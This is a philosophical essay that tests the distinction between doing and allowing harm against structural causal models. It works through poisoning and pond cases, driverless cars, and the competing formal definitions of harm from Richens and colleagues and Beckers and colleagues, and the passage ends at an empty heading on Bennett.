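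This fits well with structural causal models because it lets a modeller work in two steps. The modeller first uses a definition of actual cause to establish that some fact about the agent's behaviour caused the harm, even when a backup was waiting, and then asks whether that fact would have held without the agent. Franz's torturing the victim caused the harm and would not have occurred without Franz, so he does harm. The fact that the king did not feed his brother also caused harm, but it would have held even if the king had never existed, so the king allows harm. It no longer matters who would have inherited the throne. The same reasoning applies to the friend on the bank, since she would not have helped if she had never been there.

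The chest case is harder because two facts about Agent caused Patient's death, and the counterfactual test classifies them differently. Agent's weight is on Patient's chest, which would not have been true without him, so this fact counts as an action. He also does not get up, which would still have been true without him, so this fact counts as an inaction. Both are causes because Patient would have lived had either been different. Woollard recommends choosing the relevant fact by combining the test with Quinn's account, which selects the agent's most direct contribution to the harm, or with some other method. The combined test is only as good as that method, and a modeller who chose whichever fact gave the expected verdict would again fail the independence test.

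### The poisoner who could still warn her victim

Even a modeller who has settled what doing nothing means must decide when it starts. This morning, Agent put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon. It is now just before teatime, and he will die unless she warns him. She says nothing. Let *P* be 1 if she poisons the tea, *W* be 1 if she warns him, and *D* be 1 if he dies:

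*D* := *P* × (1 − *W*)

If Agent's inaction is taken to start now, when the poison is already in the pot, the modeller leaves *P* at 1 and sets *W* to 0, so *D* = 1 and Agent allows the death. If it is taken to start this morning, *P* = 0 and *W* = 0, so *D* = 0 and she does harm. Both calculations are correct, and the equation does not determine which starting time to use.

One could reply that she has behaved in two ways, by poisoning the tea and by keeping quiet, and that each should be judged separately. That seems right as a description. Jason Hanna, one of the philosophers who introduced such cases, says that in failing to warn the man she would be failing to prevent her earlier behaviour from becoming a killing, but the failure would not itself be a killing. But Agent has to decide this afternoon whether to warn him, and she needs to know how strong a reason would justify keeping quiet.

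Hanna tests this with two choices, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one, Agent can either warn the man or save five other people from drowning. If failing to warn him were merely allowing harm, Agent should save the five, as people normally should when they can save either one stranger or five. Intuitively, though, she must save the man she poisoned. So failing to warn him seems harder to justify than merely allowing a death.

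In the other choice, five people are about to drink from the poisoned pot. The agent can reach them in time only by driving down a narrow mountain path, where an innocent person lies unconscious in her way. It seems wrong for her to drive over that person. But if failing to warn the five were equivalent to killing them, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five, and she should drive over the one. Failing to warn therefore seems easier to justify than doing harm.

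If both of Hanna's intuitions are right, a baseline that starts now makes Agent's silence too easy to justify, and one that starts this morning makes it too hard to justify. A modeller could run the test from both times and report a third category for agents who do harm relative to the earlier baseline but only allow it relative to the later one. This would identify cases like the poisoner's without any prior judgement about them, but it would not explain why they should fall morally between doing and allowing harm.

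Ingmar Persson doubts that there is a good explanation. Someone who gives special importance to what she does now needs to say why the present matters so much. Someone who gives special importance to her own agency, past or present, seems self-indulgent to Persson, because she cares more about the rights she violates than about equally serious violations by others. Hanna's intuitions seem to require a defence of both attitudes, since they imply that Agent's past act gives the man she poisoned priority over the drowning strangers, and that her present act of driving over someone is worse than letting her past act take its course.

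Persson gives an example in which hardly any time passes. Agent is holding a gun and feels a spasm starting in her finger. Unless she represses it, the gun will go off and kill Vic. If she lets the spasm run its course, she does harm under the absence test, because without her there would be no finger on the trigger. But if the baseline is instead one where only her agency is suspended, the gun still fires, so she allows the harm. Persson describes her as letting herself kill unintentionally. He denies that it could matter morally whether a twitch is internal or external to us, so he would presumably find neither baseline morally significant.

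These stories are contrived, but Charlotte Franziska Unruh argues that the problem is common. She thinks they belong to a larger class of cases with complicated causal chains, in which an agent is relevant to a harm in more than one way. One example is people deciding whether to limit the damage from their own past carbon emissions. Those who do nothing merely allow harm to future generations if we measure from today, but they do harm if we measure from before the emissions.

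### Machines that are always running

A driverless car has no obvious way of doing nothing, because it may be steering, accelerating and braking all the time even while it holds its lane. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* describes a car taking a passenger to hospital down a road too narrow for it to swerve, with an innocent pedestrian trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will arrive too late and die, but if it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian.

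Suppose a self-driving car drives on and kills a pedestrian. If doing nothing means continuing as before, the pedestrian dies in the comparison case too, so the car merely allows his death. If it means that the car is absent, the pedestrian lives, so the car does harm. If it means that the car's computer shuts down, the answer depends on how the car is built. A car that brakes when its computer fails would have stopped, while one that coasts might not have. A manufacturer could then turn a doing into an allowing by changing what the car does when its computer fails, even if the computer never fails and the collision is the same.

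Woollard argues that the car should have to stop, because it would be utterly implausible to permit it to crush the pedestrian. She argues that the simplest explanation is that driving on would be a kind of doing harm. If she is right, the baseline should not be the car continuing as before.

Doing nothing is the wrong baseline for human drivers too. Suppose a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver, distracted or too scared to react, doesn't swerve. Woollard suggests that we would still treat the driver as doing harm, although the driver only failed to act. She contrasts this with a man who sees a log rolling downhill towards his enemy and, wanting him hurt, chooses not to block it with a stone. He may act wrongly, but he does not seem to do the harm. In both cases, someone lets a moving object hit a person. The cases differ, according to Woollard, because we treat the car as an extension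 of the driver's body. In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, she says the same of a trolley and its driver.

A modeller therefore has to know which objects count as part of the agent before she can remove the agent or hold him still. People have a settled understanding of this for ordinary cars but not for driverless ones, and Woollard thinks that existing concepts may leave the answer open. People may need new conventions about whether an owner, a user or somebody else counts as doing what the car does, or whether to treat the car itself as an agent. Once a convention exists, a modeller can look it up, much as she can find out who owns a lifebuoy. But the people who write the convention cannot use the inaction test to decide who does harm, because they would have to settle what counts as part of the agent before applying it.

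It also matters whose inaction we are considering. Geoff Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A driverless car can either brake and let the motorcyclist kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake, because requiring it to intervene would be too demanding. This description treats braking as the passive option, even though braking is also an action.

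Woollard questions whether the requirement would be too demanding on anyone if the car were empty. Many of the usual reasons for permitting people to allow harm concern what an agent would have to sacrifice to help, and she doubts that a car's body belongs to it in the way that a person's does. The programmers would not have to do anything extra either, since they must already programme some ethical response to such situations, and programming the car to accelerate need not be more work than programming it to brake. They may have no option that counts as doing nothing.

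According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human can. Reasons against doing harm that come from the victim's status therefore seem to apply equally to machines. Reasons that come from the agent's personal point of view might not, because a machine may have no subjective experiences. Woollard's treatment of the two cars fits this division, since the pedestrian on the hospital road needs the same protection whoever is driving, while the empty car has little claim to be left alone.

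Some people think automated cars should simply not swerve. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, considers how someone could defend this view while accepting that people should divert a runaway trolley in an apparently similar case. Appealing to inaction is not enough to defend both positions, because leaving a trolley on its track looks just as passive as keeping a car in its lane.

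### Having nothing to do with it

Even if someone found a baseline that sorted all these cases correctly, they would still have to show why doing harm should be harder to justify than allowing it. The usual argument starts from a world in which the jogger does not exist and the man drowns. The jogger is not responsible for that death. If we add the jogger to that world, running past, and change nothing else, he still seems to contribute nothing to the drowning, so it seems unfair to hold him responsible for it.

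Bennett thinks this argument is muddled. In the first world, the drowning has no connection with how the jogger exercised his agency. In the second, he could have pulled the man out but chose not to. Bennett sees no significant likeness between the thought "I could have prevented it, but I did not" and the thought "I had nothing to do with it". The objection applies equally to absence and to suspended agency, since someone who is away or unconscious also has no choice to answer for.

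This seems to be a decisive objection to the argument about responsibility. The inaction test compares outcomes, and two identical outcomes can differ in whether anyone could have prevented them. But a defender of the baseline can say that it measures what the victim had without the agent's help. She doesn't have to claim that the jogger is as innocent as a man who was never there.

The best version of this reply draws on Kamm's account of letting die. Kamm argues that when an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help at that time. He has a stronger claim against the agent to what he has independently of the agent's current efforts. The stranger at the pond's edge did not need the pusher's help to stay alive, and the pusher took his life. The drowning man could have kept his life only through the jogger's help, so the jogger did not take anything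 the man had without him, though he may still be responsible for the death and deserve severe blame for it.

This reply gives the baseline a moral purpose, but that purpose doesn't exactly match the line between doing and allowing. Kamm accepts that some killings may share the features that make letting die more acceptable, and holds that those killings are morally equivalent to letting die. Her phrase "current efforts" also raises again the question of when the agent's inaction starts. By teatime, the man with the poisoned teapot can survive only with Agent's help, so he too would lose only what her current efforts could give him. If he still has a stronger claim to her help than five drowning strangers do, that must be because of what she did in the morning.

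## Harm measured against a default action or a default utility

Computer scientists who define harm in structural causal models usually let the modeller choose a point of comparison other than doing nothing. Most of them want to define harm, not to distinguish doing it from allowing it, but any definition of when an agent harms someone also determines whether the pusher and the jogger do.

### Worse off than she would have been

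Formal work on harm starts from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls this probably the most widely held view. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it by comparing how she actually fares with how she fares in the closest possible world without the event. In a structural causal model, an intervention defines the comparison world, so nobody has to judge which world is closest.

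The philosopher Ben Bradley thought two problems for the account were especially serious, and Beckers and colleagues illustrate both with stories about Batman. One problem is preemption, as with Franz and Hans. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

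In the other story, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though intuitively Batman only failed to benefit him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) treats such omissions as one of the most serious challenges to the account.

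The account implies too little harm in the heart attack case and too much in the golf clubs case, so neither loosening nor tightening it will fix both. Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted philosophers to use better-behaved notions instead. Others have tried to repair the account. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman defends a version that he thinks solves the preemption problem, but critics reply that no repair offered so far works.

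### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. Instead of asking what would have happened without the action, they ask what would have happened had the agent taken a default action, which the modeller chooses. Let *a* be the agent's action, *x* the circumstances that the action cannot affect, *y* the outcome, and *U* a measure of how good all this is for the person affected. Let *ā* be the default action, and let *Y*(*ā*) be the outcome it would have produced. The harm is then:

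*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*(*ā*) = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

The sum runs over every outcome *y′* that the default action might have produced. Each term multiplies the probability of *y′*, given what actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been under *y′*. If she would have been worse off, the second factor is 0, so these outcomes do not offset the ones in which she would have been better off. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The expected harm of an action, before it is taken, is the average of *h* over the action's possible outcomes.

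Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are the same, but they say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. They offer no data on this preference, though it is easy to understand.

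Their model gives each patient three hidden traits, which are independent of one another. Let *B* be 1 if the patient is robust enough to recover untreated, *R* be 1 if he is resistant to treatment 1, and *A* be 1 if he is allergic to treatment 2. The probabilities of these traits are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If *Y* is 1 when he recovers, then:

*Y* := *B* if he gets no treatment

*Y* := max(*B*, 1 − *R*) if he gets treatment 1

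*Y* := 1 − *A* if he gets treatment 2

If the default is no treatment, the harm to a patient who dies after treatment 1 is 0, because he must have been resistant and not robust, and so would have died untreated. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but being allergic is independent of being robust. There is a 0.5 chance that he would have recovered untreated, so the harm is 0.5. Before treatment, the expected harm of treatment 2 is the chance that a patient is both robust and allergic, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

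| Option | Chance of recovery | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which is also the gain in the chance of recovery. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Someone who cares only about expected utility will therefore be indifferent between the treatments. To prefer treatment 1, a person must give harm extra weight, which Richens and colleagues call harm aversion.

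The example looks like a statistical version of doing and allowing, since everyone who dies after treatment 1 dies of the disease and everyone who dies after treatment 2 dies of the drug. But the formula does not count every death the drug causes. The drug kills 20% of patients, yet the expected harm is only 0.1 because half of those killed would have died of the disease anyway, which makes their deaths cases of preemption.

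The expected harm of 0.1 also depends on how many of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated. No trial can establish this, because nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without the drug. If only patients who would have died untreated are allergic, treatment 2 never kills anyone who would have lived, and its expected harm is 0. If only patients who would have recovered untreated are allergic, its expected harm is 0.2. In both cases, half of the untreated patients and 80% of those who get treatment 2 recover, so a trial would produce the same results.

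Some statisticians consider this a reason to abandon the approach, which Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn called "dangerously misguided" in 2023. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value, and supplies axioms for preferences that depend on what would have happened otherwise. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, prefer what they call an interventionist definition, on which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the existing standard of care. A trial can establish whether a treatment is harmful in this sense. But the definition still needs a baseline, and it makes treatments 1 and 2 equally good, which removes the difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to measure.

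The statistical objection matters less for the pond cases, because we know enough about pushes, water and people who can't swim to say what would have happened. The difficulty in those cases is choosing the default.

### How the default moves

If the agent takes the default action, *a* and *ā* are the same, so the two utilities in the formula are equal and the harm is 0, whatever the equations for the victim are. So when inaction is the default, inaction never harms anyone, as on the test that compares the agent with someone keeping still. The jogger scores 0 and the pusher 1, but the man on Patient's chest also scores 0.

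Richens and colleagues do not always use inaction as the default, so the same omission can have different harm values in the same model. Suppose a bystander with no duty of care decides not to treat a patient, who dies. Richens and colleagues take not treating him as the default, so the harm is 0. Now suppose clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but she gives nothing and a patient with the same disease dies. Here they take treatment 1 as the default. The patient was not robust, so treatment 1 would have saved him unless he was resistant, and the harm is 0.6.

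They handle the golf clubs the same way. If Alice has no obligation to give Bob her clubs, the default is that she keeps them, and keeping them does no harm. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and the harm of keeping them is 1. This solves the problem of failure to benefit by using Alice's obligations to determine the default.

Basing the default on obligations does not help much to distinguish doing from allowing. Suppose the jogger is the lifeguard on duty. The obvious default is now a rescue, so his score rises from 0 to 1, the same as the pusher's. His duty makes letting the man drown much worse, but he still seems to allow the death rather than cause it as the pusher does. Defaults based on duties tend to classify wrongful allowings as harms and permissible ones as harmless, so they fail the classification test on cases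 like this one.

*Counterfactual harm* gives no general method for choosing the default. It compares this choice to choosing a control group in a medical trial. A drug's effect depends on what researchers compare it with, and the definition of a treatment effect doesn't specify whether that should be a placebo or the best existing drug. According to the paper, the wording of a question about harm often implies a comparison.

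Changing the default between comparisons can lead in a circle, as Sawant and Stensrud show with an invented example about latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes, from death to a cure without side effects:

| Option | Outcomes, with ranks from 1 (worst) to 6 (best) |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
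| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. A hospital that always compares a new drug with its current practice could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, even though weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

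Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to counting harmed patients without regard to how much each one gains or loses. That is part of the cause, and the formula of Richens and colleagues avoids it by weighing each loss. But the circle also depends on the default changing. If the default were always no treatment, strong antibiotics would leave at most half of patients worse off and weak ones would leave at least two-thirds worse off, so the hospital would never make the second switch.

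Someone could also fix the default by a rule. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns software that learns which actions to take by trial and error. It compares two actions and counts a person as harmed by the one that is better on average if he would have done better with the other. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing anyone's duties. But it measures only the harm done by actions that are better on average, so it does not cover the pusher.

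### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues put the default in the victim's well-being instead, as the default utility *d*. Suppose that *X* = *x* actually occurs and the outcome is *o*. Then *X* = *x* harms a person if there is an alternative value *x′* such that:

- **H1.** The utility of *o* is lower than *d*.
- **H2.** There is an outcome *o′*, better for him than *o*, such that *X* = *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′*.

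It *strictly* harms him if, in addition:

- **H3.** The outcome that would really have followed from *x′* is at least as good for him as *o*.

H2 uses "caused" in the sense of Halpern's modified definition, which lets us hold some facts at their actual values while changing *X* to *x′*. If we hold fixed that no cannonball killed Batman and remove his heart attack, he lives, so H2 holds. H1 holds too, because the default utility is that of being alive.

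In the golf clubs example, let *G* be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and *O* be 1 if Robin has them, so that *O* := *G*. H2 holds because Batman's decision caused Robin to go without clubs. But Robin is not entitled to expect clubs, so Beckers and colleagues set *d* to the utility of having none. Robin's utility is not below *d*, so H1 fails and Batman does not harm him. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought clubs for Robin, his faithful caddy, at the start of every past season, *d* would plausibly be the utility of having the clubs, and Batman would harm Robin by keeping them.

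Beckers and colleagues then consider a diner who decides not to tip his waiter. The equation is the same as before, with the tip in place of the clubs, and the utilities can be the same too. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so *d* is the utility of receiving one, and the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, *d* is the utility of not receiving one, so the diner does not harm the waiter. The two cases differ only in the default utility, and Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general recipe for choosing it.

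H3 matters when the alternative would have been worse. In their example, a self-driving car with Bob at the wheel finds a stationary car ahead. It would hit that car in 8 seconds, and Bob would need 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him. Let Bob's utility be 0.5 if he hits the fence, 0 if he hits the stationary car, and 1 if he is unhurt. If we remove the swerve but hold fixed that he did not hit the stationary car, he is unhurt. With *d* = 1, the swerve therefore harms him. But without the swerve he would in fact have hit the stationary car, so H3 fails for that alternative, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

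Bob thinks he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the modeller adds "alert Bob" as a third option, H3 holds for that option and the car strictly harms him. Whether the car counts as harming Bob therefore depends on which options the model includes as well as on *d*.

### What the two teams say against each other

The two groups have criticised each other's definitions at length. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard, very reliable drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction much worse than his original illness. The doctor clearly harmed him, but the formula gives a harm of 0 because the doctor took the natural default action, which is to prescribe the standard drug.

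Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and need not be harmless or morally preferable. Its measured harm is zero because it is compared with itself. To know whether the drug harmed the patient, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do, we should compare it with no treatment, and then the harm is positive.

This gets the case right, but Beckers and colleagues object in their 2024 version that a default serves little purpose if any action can be one. Richens and colleagues set out to determine whether an action caused harm, but they determine only whether it caused harm compared with a chosen alternative.

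Philosophers have had much the same argument. Alastair Norcross holds that we can say only that an act is better or worse for someone than a particular alternative. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the ordinary idea that an act can simply harm someone. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* takes a middle position, in which the questions that arise in a situation about what is good for a person determine which alternatives are relevant.

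The objection is serious, but it also applies to default utilities. The definition of Beckers and colleagues can determine whether there was harm only once someone has chosen *d*. They require a default for how well the victim fares instead of a default for what the agent does.

Richens and colleagues answer with a drowning soldier. His officer is standing on the riverbank and has a responsibility to help him if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Let *R* be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue, *F* be 1 if the first sharpshooter fires, *S* be 1 if the second does, and *D* be 1 if the soldier dies:

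*F* := *R*

*S* := 1 − *R*

*D* := 1 − *R* × (1 − *F*) × (1 − *S*)

The actual values are *R* = 0, *F* = 0 and *S* = 1, so *D* = 1. If we hold *F* at 0 and set *R* to 1, then *S* becomes 0 and the soldier lives. The officer's staying put is therefore an actual cause of the death. The default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead, since otherwise the sharpshooter would not have harmed the soldier either. So H1 and H2 both hold, and the officer counts as harming a man he could not have saved. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 0 with either choice of default, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

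Beckers and colleagues answer that this is a difficulty for theories of causation in general. They describe an officer with two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who does the opposite of what he is told, so one of them will shoot the victim whether or not the officer gives the order. The officer seems to cause the death if he gives the order, but this is much less plausible if he doesn't, even though the causal structure is the same in both cases. They suggest that one could appeal to the moral difference between ordering a shooting and not ordering one, but they set the problem aside. That may be reasonable for a definition of harm, but it is a serious gap for an account of doing and allowing, which has to explain that moral difference.

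The formula of Richens and colleagues gives the right answer for the officer but can fail in cases of preemption. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the formula gives a harm of 0. They therefore add a version that measures harm only along certain causal paths. The modeller blocks the path from Alice's action through Eve's by holding Eve to what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs if Alice doesn't rob him, so the harm is 1.

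But the modeller has to decide which paths to block. Richens and colleagues give two cases with the same causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. They think Alice harms Bob in the first case but not the second. To get these verdicts, they block the path through Eve when Alice steals and leave it open when she shoots Bob out of mercy.

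Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the results, and that anyone who uses paths needs a more principled way of choosing them. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who study causal effects routinely specify paths, and that the direct harm of a shooting and its overall harm are two real quantities. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't establish which quantity to use when we want to know whether Alice did harm. Richens and colleagues' own choices seem to follow prior judgements about theft and mercy, and such choices would fail the independence test.

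Richens and colleagues also object that H2 requires only that *some* alternative would have been better. In a model with all three options, a doctor who gives treatment 1 therefore harms every patient who dies but would have survived treatment 2. With survival as the default utility, this comes to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients. Treatment 2 also harms 0.16 of them, namely the allergic patients whom treatment 1 would have saved, so the measure no longer distinguishes the two treatments. Richens and colleagues grant that this could be the right measure for a doctor who knew in advance how each patient would respond, but people do not normally assess the harms of a medicine this way.

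The deepest disagreement is over whether failing to benefit someone can count as harming him. Richens and colleagues describe a woman who doesn't give Bob a golf club and has no obligation to. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob Bob, and Eve goes on to rob him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding the club. To count Eve as harming Bob, Beckers and colleagues must set the default utility *d* above the utility of being robbed, but then the woman also counts as harming him. Richens and colleagues think that she merely failed to benefit him.

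Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict and deny that it is a problem. Causing someone to go without a golf club is very different from causing someone to be robbed, and in their view saying that she harmed Bob implies no blame, since forest fires harm people too. For the same reason, they don't object when their definition finds no harm in a theft whose victim never notices because a kind colleague gives him his money back. The definition gives this result if *d* is what the victim started with. Richens and colleagues insist that stealing from him was still harmful.

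If harm is morally neutral, Beckers and colleagues have no reason to want their definition to treat the jogger and the pusher differently. It was not designed to determine who did harm. The two approaches are easily mixed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) is about what outsiders can infer about an AI system's future decisions. It cites Beckers and colleagues for its causal definition of harm, but its formula compares one decision with a baseline decision, much as Richens and colleagues do.

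### How the victim was doing before

Some philosophers would avoid defaults by comparing the victim with himself at an earlier time. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, argues that an event harms someone if and only if it causes him to be worse off than before. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, also finds a comparison with the past more plausible than one with what would otherwise have happened, but she combines it with the idea that simply being badly off can be a harm.

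This baseline has the advantage that we can look it up. Robin had no golf clubs yesterday and has none today, so he is no worse off, and we can tell this without knowing what Batman owed him. Preemption is not a problem either if our theory of causation can handle it, because Batman was alive before his heart attack and dead after it.

However, both pond victims were alive a few minutes ago and are now dead, so the pusher and the jogger differ on this account only if one caused his victim's death and the other didn't. Zhou relies on common-sense judgements about causes without committing himself to a theory. Most theories of causation count the jogger's omission as a cause, and on those theories the jogger harms the drowning man just as the pusher harms the stranger.

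Comparing someone's situation with an earlier state also requires choosing a particular earlier time. Bob, who has paid for his clubs, is worse off than he was before he went to the shop, when he still had his money. He is no worse off than he was just after paying, when he had neither money nor clubs, unless his claim to the clubs counts as part of how well off he was. The inaction test faced the same difficulty in the case of the woman who poisoned the teapot.

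### Failing to benefit is not allowing harm

Richens and colleagues say that the bystander who doesn't treat a dying patient fails to benefit him rather than harming him, and add that this may still be reprehensible. The jogger's case is similar. But the distinction between harming and failing to benefit differs from the one between doing and allowing harm. When Batman keeps his golf clubs, Robin suffers no harm, so there is none for Batman to allow. Zhou separates harming someone from someone's suffering harm, and in those terms the drowning man, who loses his life, suffers harm whether or not anybody harmed him. The Doctrine is about how agents are related to harms of this kind.

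A failure to benefit can also be an action. Suppose Batman burns his own clubs, which he had meant to give to Robin. Robin had no claim to them. Batman's action leaves Robin without clubs, but it doesn't harm him.

Neither formal definition puts the jogger in a category of his own. If his default action is to run on, he scores 0, as Batman does, so a man's drowning gets the same number as a friend's lack of golf clubs. If we instead use a default utility and set it at survival, H1 and H2 both hold, and the jogger harms the drowning man in the same sense that the pusher harms the stranger.

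A default utility belongs to the victim, so it can't distinguish between two people who both caused him to fall below it. Different default utilities might separate the pusher from the jogger when they have different victims, since a man standing safely on the bank can expect to live and one already drowning can't. But when the pusher and the jogger are at the same pond, where *D* := *P* × *N*, there is one victim, one outcome and one default utility. H1 then holds for both agents or for neither, and H2 holds for both, since the stranger would have lived if either had acted differently. The same problem arose with Eve and the woman with the golf club.

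A default action belongs to the agent, so it can be used to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. This suggests using the default utility to decide whether the victim was harmed, and the default action to decide whether the agent did or allowed the harm.

| Case | Is the person below the default utility? | Is he worse off than under the agent's default action? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man pushes the stranger in | Yes | Yes | Does harm |
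| The jogger runs past | Yes | No | Allows harm |
| Batman keeps his clubs | No | No | Neither |

To count as allowing the harm, the jogger must also have been able to prevent it. The ordinary test is whether the man would have lived had the jogger acted differently. By the same test, the officer on the riverbank did not allow the harm, because the man would have died whatever the officer did.

The combined test might take its default utility from the victim's past. That would give the right answers for the cases in the table and for a thief who steals half of somebody's lottery winnings, since the victim had all of them before. But it would no longer support the verdict on the American waiter, who never had the tip. The third column would also still depend on what counts as each agent's default action.

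## Action and inaction in Quinn, positive and negative facts in Bennett

A modeller might do without a default action by classifying the agent's own behaviour instead of comparing it with an alternative. Quinn holds that an agent does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows it if that contribution is an inaction. Bennett thinks this leaves the difference between action and inaction unexplained, and he tries to explain it by asking how many of the ways the agent could have moved would have led to the harm.

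### The most direct contribution

People who allow harm are usually doing something else at the time. The mountain rescuer who leaves the third man in the path of the boulder is driving two others to hospital, and Quinn needs a reason not to count this action as her contribution to the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his criterion is that one contribution is more direct than a second if the second helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first. The rescuer's driving explains the man's death only because it explains why she didn't free him, so her most direct contribution is her failure to free him. In the case where she pushes the boulder at him, her most direct contribution is the push.

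A structural causal model can represent directness. Let *G* be 1 if she drives on, *R* be 1 if she frees the man, and *D* be 1 if he dies:

*R* := 1 − *G*

*D* := 1 − *R*

She drives on, so *G* = 1, *R* = 0 and *D* = 1. If we hold *R* at 0, the man dies whatever value we give *G*. The whole effect of *G* on *D* passes through *R*, so *R* is the more direct contribution. (The sketch stretches the rule that different variables must stand for distinct things, since driving on is partly a matter of not stopping to free him.)

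The modeller still has to know that *R* = 0 is an inaction, and Quinn gives her little help. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Quinn describes allowed harm as harm that occurs because the agent did not perform some kind of action that she might have performed. Bennett, in *Negation and Abstention*, replies that this depends on what kinds of action there are. If not pushing a vehicle is a kind of action, someone who pushes a vehicle off a cliff has failed to perform it and merely allows the crash. Quinn would obviously deny that not pushing is a kind of action, but Bennett thinks he must then explain what makes something negative.

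Quinn holds that the distinction between action and inaction needs no further analysis. That seems reasonable for the pond cases, since everyone can tell, without first settling who killed whom, that pushing is an action and failing to rescue is not. But a modeller who relies on this ability is putting those judgments into the model by hand.

### The passenger who lets the train run on

Quinn also makes an exception to the rule that people do harm by acting. In his example, you are on a train heading towards some drowning people whom you want to save, and someone is tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you leave it running to reach the drowning people. Quinn thinks you kill the person on the track, even though you do nothing, because you intend the train to keep moving and what it does therefore counts as your action. If you had left it running for some other reason, and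 had not minded if somebody else stopped it, you would only have allowed his death.

Let *S* be 1 if the passenger stops the train and *D* be 1 if the person on the track dies. Then *D* := 1 − *S*, and both passengers have *S* = 0 and *D* = 1. The equation is the same whatever the passenger's reason, so a model that gives Quinn's verdicts needs variables for her purposes. Let *W* be 1 if she wants the train to carry her to the drowning people, and let *L* be 1 if she is too lazy to get up and pull the brake:

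*S* := (1 − *W*) × (1 − *L*)

*D* := 1 − *S*

The rescuer has *W* = 1 and *L* = 0, and the lazy passenger has *W* = 0 and *L* = 1. Swapping *W* and *L* leaves the equations unchanged, just as swapping the push and the failure to rescue did when both men were at the same pond. The modeller could break the symmetry by adding a variable for whether the passenger would mind if someone else pulled the brake, since only the rescuer would. But her only reason for adding it would be that minding matters in Quinn's theory.

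This doesn't make the account fail the independence test, because we can ask what a passenger wanted without first deciding whether she killed anyone. Its verdicts are harder to accept. On this account, a passenger hurrying to save several lives kills the person on the track, while one who can't be bothered to stand up merely lets him die. That is less absurd than it sounds, because the Doctrine is about justification, and laziness would not justify even letting someone die. Still, Woollard's distracted driver, who fails to swerve as his car skids into a pedestrian, seems to do harm even though the skid serves no purpose of his. If a vehicle's movements can count as a person's own, it is doubtful that they do so because of his purposes.

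### Bennett's weakest fact

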